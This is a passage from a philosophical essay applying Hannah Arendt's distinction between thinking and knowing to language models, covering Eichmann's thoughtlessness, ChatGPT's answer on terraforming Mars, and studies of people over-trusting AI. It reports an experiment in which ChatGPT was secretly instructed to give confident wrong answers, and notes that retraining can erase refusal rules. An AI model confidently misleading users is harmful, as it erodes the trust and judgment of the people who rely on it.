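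A model can write both the question and the answer in Arendt's two-in-one, but Socrates had to go on living with the inner partner he contradicted. A model can argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in the next, with no such partner to object in between. A contradiction within a single text may spoil the answer, which is a reason to remove it, but a different reason from the one Socrates had.

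The most direct difficulty is that reasoning text serves a practical purpose. Labourdette, in *The machine that writes to itself*, explains that a model uses a fixed amount of computation for each word, so a longer text gives it more computing time, and the text also serves as its working memory. Since 2024 developers have trained models by rewarding them for reasoning that leads to good results. When a model reasons its way to a correct answer and stops, the activity serves an outside aim and comes to an end, both of which Arendt treats as marks of knowing.

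The way an activity was trained does not settle what it is. Natural selection shaped human brains through survival and reproduction, but people also use them to wonder about infinity. A pianist who learned a sonata for an examination can play it twenty years later for no purpose. So we should also look at a case where there is no answer to reach.

Suppose that the daughter whose father died after an unfinished quarrel writes to a model without asking for advice. Before replying, the model writes to itself that reassurance would be too easy. It considers suggesting that the quarrel was a form of closeness, drops this because she might hear it as an excuse, and decides to ask what she had been waiting for him to say. No fact would show that this was the right response. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan allows that models may be worthy partners in philosophical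 discussion, and notes that a web search could not find many of their more striking phrases. The model in this example could be a worthy partner too.

A language model's reasoning still aims at a reply, but so does a friend's when she considers what to say. In Arendt's terms, the friend's thinking would more likely come on the way home, when nobody expects a reply and she finds herself going over her own father's last year. An engineer could imitate this by leaving a model running with no user and feeding its own text back to it. The model might fill pages about fathers and quarrels with no aim beyond continuing. This would literally meet Arendt's requirement that thinking have no outside aim, but few people would feel that it settled whether the model thinks. Because the friend has a father and the model does not, Arendt's requirement that thinking start from living experience excludes the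 model more plausibly than the one about aims does.

### Another meaning of the word

Philosophers of mind often ask a different question. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) define thinking as movement from one mental state to another, which can be entirely unconscious. They are answering Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argued that language models do not think because they would have to be rational if they thought, and they would not be rational. Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. A pupil who draws the wrong conclusion in a mathematics exercise has still drawn a conclusion, so a system that reasoned badly would still be thinking.

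Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. Someone who got sick after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, may feel ill at the smell of it even after learning that poison was to blame. Reasons do not remove the association, but it fades if the smell is repeatedly present without the sickness (extinction) or comes to be paired with something pleasant (counterconditioning). Gottlieb and colleagues count a mental transition as associative if only these methods can change it.

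They then look at how people change models. A toy model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously" until further training on Wikipedia weakens the link. They regard this as extinction, and they regard human raters' low scores for "that's a stupid question" as counterconditioning. Conversation is the hard case, because telling a model that Baltimore is not in Texas looks very much like giving it a reason. They answer that conversation leaves the model's stored values unchanged, that its beliefs would have to be in those values, and that a reason it cannot come to believe cannot be its reason for anything.

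This is the weakest step, because a man with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes, yet during it he can follow an objection and change his mind. A model that spots a contradiction in its reasoning text and withdraws a conclusion seems to do something similar. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that a capacity may involve inference without the whole system inferring, as when our visual system works out distances for us. But that reply shows only that the model might not be inferring.

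Gottlieb and colleagues and Arendt use "thinking" in partly different senses. For them, a jump from "unscrupulous" to "lawyer" counts as thinking, and so would much of what Arendt calls knowing or reckoning. For her, thinking is something a person stops to do and experiences as a dialogue. A model could therefore think in their sense but not in hers. Developers use the word with a similar ambiguity. *Discourse on the AI Method of Rightly Reasoning*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes the opening of a 2025 paper by Adithya Bhaskar, Xi Ye and Danqi Chen, which describes thinking as working through the consequences of one's actions and revising them. This description is very close to Hobbes's "reckoning with consequences".

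The clarification leaves some disagreement. If a process had the whole structure of an inner dialogue but nobody experienced it, Gottlieb and colleagues could still call it thinking, but Arendt could not. Their thesis would also give her an argument that models don't think, without depending on consciousness. If a model cannot respond to reasons, one voice in its reasoning text never persuades the other, and the text only looks like a dialogue.

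### What could count as evidence

Arendt's account makes her denial that machines think hard to test. If thinking leaves no product, a model's output can't show whether it thinks. The same is true of people, since a man staring out of a train window may be thinking about justice or may be half asleep.

We have more evidence that other people think than their output alone. Each of us knows thinking from our own case, and other people have similar bodies and upbringings. Heller, following Wittgenstein, points out that if a student says she was thinking about the civil war, nobody can correct her by saying that she wasn't. We accept what she says because we assume that she learned to apply the word "thinking" to something in herself. A model learned such sentences from human writing and could produce them whether or not it had anything to report. The resemblance between its words and ours is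 therefore much weaker evidence of thinking than the resemblance between two people's words, though it isn't evidence that the model doesn't think.

Researchers can also examine the activity inside a network. They might find that when a model writes about being torn between two views, two internal states are in fact competing. This would be evidence that the model's processing has the structure of a dialogue, which would matter a good deal to Gottlieb and colleagues, but it would not show that anyone was having the dialogue.

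Arendt may not have regarded thought as entirely hidden. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Arendt and the Illusion of an "Inner Life"* (2014) reports that she underlined a sentence by the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, "Thought is no 'internal thing,'" and put two exclamation marks beside it, which could mean agreement or protest. In *The Life of the Mind*, she says that thinking becomes visible in one way, through the judgments it frees a person to make. The evidence for this is how someone acts over time, which a single transcript can't show.

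### Heller's objection

Heller doubts that any such separate activity exists. Pure thinking, she writes, is either the same as mental life or "just a chimera". She argues that thinking is always about something, even in Eichmann's case, since he failed to think about the murder of the Jews. A scientist absorbed in a problem neither hears nor speaks, just like Arendt's philosopher, but the scientist wants an answer. Thinking also leaves behind thoughts and, above all, the character of the thinker.

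If Heller is right, nobody can treat knowing and thinking as separate faculties and say that models have only the first. This doesn't imply that models think, because Heller identifies thinking with human life, which includes feeling and perceiving.

The best reply uses a compromise that Heller herself offers. She adapts Kant's rule about how to treat people, suggesting that we should treat thinking as an end in itself and not only as a means. Thinking and knowing could then be two ways of engaging with the same matter, which would preserve Arendt's distinction without making them separate faculties. A mathematician could move from knowing, when only a proof will satisfy her, to thinking, when she has the proof and still wonders why it should matter that numbers behave like this.

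Heller's point about character is harder for Arendt to accommodate, and it raises the different question of whether thinking could change a machine. Years of thinking about her father will change the daughter, even if she never reaches a conclusion. The conversation about him does not change the model's weights. The system may save a note about it, or the company may later use the transcript for training, but in either case somebody else has decided what the model should keep.

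## Thoughtlessness in machines and in the people who use them

Adolf Eichmann organized the trains that carried Jews from across Europe to the death camps. Arendt reported on his 1961 trial in Jerusalem for *The New Yorker*. In her 1963 book, *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, she describes a man who talked in "stock phrases and self-invented clichés" and in bureaucratic German, which he told the court was his only language. At the gallows he declared that he did not believe in life after death, then told the witnesses that they would all soon meet again. He was repeating something people say at funerals, and he apparently didn't notice that it contradicted what he had just said.

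Arendt did not think Eichmann was stupid. He had run a complicated operation across a continent at war, and he knew his timetables, quotas and ranks. But she found no sign that he had ever stopped to ask what he was doing. The Sill of the World's *Hannah Arendt Exploring Thinking and Moral Behavior* (2017) quotes the 1971 lecture in which she explains that clichés protect us against reality, meaning the claim that every event makes on "our thinking attention" simply by happening. Nobody could respond to all these claims, but Eichmann seemed unaware that there were any.

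### How thinking might prevent evil

In the lecture, Arendt asks whether thinking as such, whatever it is about, could keep people from doing evil. If it can, she says, then everybody must be able to think, since we could hardly demand it of Eichmann if only a few people could do it. She says it also follows that thinking cannot supply commandments or a final definition of good and evil, because its own results remain open to question. She then suggests two ways such an activity could make a practical difference.

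The first is that thinking dissolves fixed rules. A man who asks himself what obedience means will find it harder to obey automatically. Arendt admits that this is dangerous, because some of Socrates' companions concluded that no rules held at all. But she thinks unexamined rules are more dangerous, because people who never examine them get used to having rules, whatever their content, and will easily exchange one set for another. In her view, many Germans gave up "Thou shalt not kill" under Hitler and took it back after 1945 just as easily. Eichmann accepted that his former duty was now called a crime as though only the vocabulary had changed.

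The second is that thinking makes me answer to myself, as Socrates answered to the partner waiting for him at home. Arendt writes in *Responsibility and Judgment* that no crime of mine is ever secret, because I witnessed it. She believed this explained why a few people refused to take part in Nazi crimes. China Heritage's *Xu Zhangrun vs. Tsinghua University* quotes her as saying that they refused because they would not live with a murderer, namely themselves. They needed no great intelligence or moral sophistication for this.

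The philosopher Paul Formosa doubts that conscience works so reliably. Arendt requires the two partners in a person's inner dialogue to be friends, but Formosa points out in *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises* that enemies can also talk if they have a peace treaty. People also get used to their own misdeeds, and Arendt concedes that some would choose the wife-murderer Bluebeard for company. Formosa suspects that she has mistaken the conscience of Socrates, a moral saint, for everybody's. He adds that her kind of conscience can only forbid, so it can stop a clerk from signing a deportation order but cannot prompt him to hide a family in his attic.

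Formosa also objects that the people who most need a conscience are the thoughtless, who by Arendt's account don't have one. This is true, and it limits her argument, which explains the people who refused much better than it shows how anyone could have reached Eichmann.

### Eichmann the believer and Heidegger the thinker

Later research has undermined Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. For *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), the German philosopher Bettina Stangneth studied Eichmann's writings and recorded conversations from his years in Argentina, most of which Arendt had never seen. Among fellow Nazis there, he boasted of his work, defended the murder of the Jews as a necessary war against an enemy, and regretted that the killing had not been completed. Stangneth concludes that he was a committed ideologue and that the dull official in the Jerusalem courtroom was largely a performance.

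If she is right, Arendt was wrong to deny that Eichmann was a fanatical antisemite, a denial she based partly on his own testimony. Her idea of thoughtlessness can still hold despite the mistake. Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher, defended it in *The New York Times* in 2014, arguing that Eichmann's ideology was itself made of clichés, and the historian Richard Wolin attacked her for it. Crooked Timber's *The Arendt Wars Continue* (2014) covers smaller questions in the quarrel, such as the place of Kant in Arendt's book. Eichmann had told the court that he tried to live by Kant's moral philosophy, and he gave a roughly correct statement of its main principle.

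Benhabib's defense fits Arendt's earlier account of ideology as deduction without experience. But if a man with no convictions and a man who argues for his convictions at length can both be thoughtless, it is hard to say what would show that someone is not thoughtless. The defense also means that Eichmann is no longer evidence that a person can do enormous evil without wicked motives.

Heidegger, by contrast, was a great thinker in Arendt's view, yet he joined the Nazi party in 1933. Formosa argues that if thinking alone protected people from doing evil, the deepest thinkers would have been the safest, and they weren't. Arendt asked only whether thinking is "among the conditions" that make people abstain from evil, so Heidegger's case does not refute her, though it does show that thinking is not enough.

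To solve this problem, Formosa uses Arendt's own terms to distinguish two ways of thinking. A critical thinker, such as Socrates, treats his conclusions as provisional until he has tested them on other people, while a "professional" thinker, such as Heidegger, assumes that he can make up his mind alone. The distinction does more than disown Heidegger, because we can check whether someone exposes his views to others. But it also means that the protection comes from conversation rather than from the silent dialogue. This leaves Arendt with a modest but still worthwhile claim, that stopping to think makes it harder to join in a crime merely because everyone else is, though it offers much less protection to someone who has thought his way into believing in the crime.

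### A chatbot without an opinion on Mars

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in March 2023, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull applied Arendt's phrase to ChatGPT, seeing "something like the banality of evil" in its answers to a moral question. Watumull had asked whether it would be moral to transform Mars so that people could live there. ChatGPT called the topic complex and controversial and listed arguments on both sides. When he pressed it for its own view, it replied that it had none, that it could be neither moral nor immoral, and that the people who designed and used it were responsible for its conduct. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) compared this last reply to the excuse of following orders.

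The stock phrases recall Eichmann, but Chomsky and colleagues' diagnosis is nearly the reverse of Arendt's. They attribute the machine's moral indifference to "unintelligence", while she insisted that Eichmann's trouble was not stupidity. They also use "thinking" differently, since their example of it is explaining that an apple falls because of gravity, which Arendt would call knowing.

The philosopher Christoph Menke's account of Eichmann in Public Seminar (2015) gives a closer comparison. Menke describes thoughtlessness as the inability to break a mechanism that automatically connects situations, impressions and opinions, which sounds a good deal like a language model. But in the same passage he recalls Arendt's remark that Eichmann could hardly ever see anything from another person's point of view. ChatGPT had the opposite problem, since it could describe several points of view on Mars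 but claimed none as its own.

We also can't learn much about whether a machine thinks from its refusal to take sides. A company could train the same network to argue passionately for settling Mars, and nobody should conclude that it had begun to think.

Calling a machine thoughtless may be a mistake, like calling a stone blind when stones were never going to see. Arendt could reproach Eichmann for thoughtlessness only because she believed that everybody is able to think. If language models cannot think, they have failed at nothing, and the reproach belongs to whoever gave them the work. A chatbot that said others were responsible might therefore be correct, although the same claim was an evasion when Eichmann made it.

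A machine that deserves no blame can still be dangerous, and Arendt's argument about rules applies fairly well here. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, often successfully. But further training can weaken or reverse such a rule, and if the model has no inner partner to live with, nothing in it would resist the change. An official who wanted to organize deportations could then use the model instead of thousands of clerks, any of whom might think about what they were doing and refuse.

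### Handing over the thinking

Like Arendt herself, many of her readers worry less about the machine than about its users. In the prologue to *The Human Condition*, written soon after the first satellite was launched in 1957, she notes that scientists can express some of their discoveries in formulas but no longer in ordinary speech. If people can do things that they cannot think or talk about, she writes, they will need machines "to do our thinking and speaking". She warns that we would become "thoughtless creatures at the mercy of every gadget which is technically possible" if know-how and thought separated permanently.

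Arendt worried there about things that people could not grasp even if they tried. Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher raise much the same worry about AI in an essay that Berkowitz (2023) presents in *The New Human-Machine World*. They say that complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding." Most recent writers who draw on Arendt have a more ordinary concern, that people now give machines work they could have done themselves.

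Costa and Murphy (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence in education*, combine Arendt with the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who held that students must work for knowledge rather than simply receive it. They are more interested in how AI affects people's ability to think than in whether it can imitate thinking. They argue that a calculator replaces one skill, whereas a chatbot gives the impression that thinking itself takes no effort. It also turns every matter into a problem with a quick answer, although critical thinking consists largely of posing problems. They write that thinking "cannot be relegated to others (or machines)". They don't want schools to ban the technology, but they do want teachers to value the work of learning over its products, and students to practice what they call intellectual honesty, which includes being the real authors of their work.

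Costa and Murphy translate *Verstand* as "understanding", a translation Arendt rejected, and describe thinking as the gateway to it. This makes thinking a stage in producing knowledge, a role Arendt wanted to free it from. It also hides a difficulty in applying her ideas to schools. A student who has a chatbot write her essay on the causes of the First World War has mostly avoided knowing. She may also have avoided thinking, but so did many students who wrote their essays by hand.

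*I Am, But Do I Think?* (Figueroa, 2026) argues that the problem predates chatbots. It traces hostility toward philosophers back to ancient Greece and claims that capitalist societies value thinking only when it makes money. In Figueroa's view, people who outsource thought to AI to be more productive continue this habit and risk losing the moral judgment that Arendt thought kept them from evil. Her remedy is philosophy as a way of life. Arendt would probably have agreed about productivity, but Heidegger's support for the Nazis is a reason to hesitate over the remedy, and Arendt expected everybody to think, including people who never read philosophy.

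A friend asked Roger Berkowitz, who directs the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, about a video of Arendt lecturing on Eichmann in 1967. The video was an AI fabrication that stitched together paraphrases of her book. Heidegger observed that a carpenter doesn't notice his hammer until he hits his thumb with it. We usually want tools to go unnoticed while we use them, but Berkowitz (2026) argues in *Friction Is A Civic Virtue* that AI becomes dangerous when it does. He wants laws that require permanent labels on whatever AI generates, because a label "forces a pause" in which people can think. A label would have helped his friend with the factual question of whether Arendt had said these things. It is less clear that a label would also make anyone think, since people quickly learn to click past warnings.

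In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) disagree with the idea that AI simply replaces reflection. They look at people who ask ChatGPT to describe them based on their past conversations. One blogger remarked that the result "sounded like me without being about me", and a Reddit user joked that his flattering portrait fitted basically everyone on Reddit. They say users typically begin by enjoying the recognition, then notice that something is off, correct it, and share the result for others to compare. In doing this, users exercise judgment in Arendt's sense, since they consider how a thing appears to other people. The evidence comes from blog posts, press articles, a Reddit thread and a few academic studies, so it favors people who had something to say about the experience and leaves out those who liked their portrait and never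 wrote about it.

### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania tested what they call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) reports their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all. Each participant got seven problems of a type that invites a quick wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

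In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a confident explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its answer 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent if it was wrong. People working alone got 46 percent of the problems right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71 percent right when it was set to be accurate and 32 percent when it was set to err. They were also more confident than people working alone, at 77 points out of 100 compared with 65.

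The figure of 80 percent overstates the surrender, because many people would have given the AI's wrong answer anyway. The fall from 46 to 32 percent measures the harm better, but it averages in the people who never opened the chat. If the faulty advice had no effect on them, the fall among those who consulted the AI was about 27 points.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and immediately told them whether they were right. These participants rejected faulty advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the control group. But they also scored much higher without AI, so access to a faulty AI still lowered their scores by about 19 points, compared with about 12 in the control group.

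Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system that is usually right can be sensible. Their participants had no warning that this one would be wrong about half the time, so their trust looks less foolish.

These experiments seem to have measured something other than thinking in Arendt's sense. The price of the ball follows from two premises, so working it out is reckoning, and the experimenters scored the answers as right or wrong. Someone thoughtless in Arendt's sense, as she judged Eichmann to be, might have scored well. Shaw and Nave also found that people with higher scores on a short intelligence test resisted faulty advice better, whereas Arendt held that thoughtlessness has little to do with intelligence. The results do bear indirectly on thinking, since a person who doesn't stop to check a sum may be no more likely to stop over a question that has no answer, but we can't tell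 from these experiments whether that is true.

### Questions from a machine

AI might also prompt people to think. Shaw and Nave note that an answer that surprises the user can trigger more deliberation. In *Arendt and Big Data*, Berkowitz (2022) introduces a paper by the philosopher Daniel Brennan, who finds hope in the possibility that big data could assist the conversation with oneself.

The daughter whose father died after a quarrel had an exchange of this kind when the model asked what she had been waiting for him to say. If she were still considering the question a week later, that would be thinking by any of Arendt's standards, and it would have begun with a machine. In the 1971 lecture, Arendt stresses that Socrates perplexed others because he was perplexed himself, and a model may be incapable of that. But an inscription on a gravestone can keep a visitor thinking even though it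 isn't perplexed.

Unlike a gravestone, the model can reply. If the daughter types that she doesn't know what she was waiting for and asks for suggestions, it will give her three sensitive and plausible ones within seconds. She may recognize one as true, or she may just take the best one and stop thinking about it.
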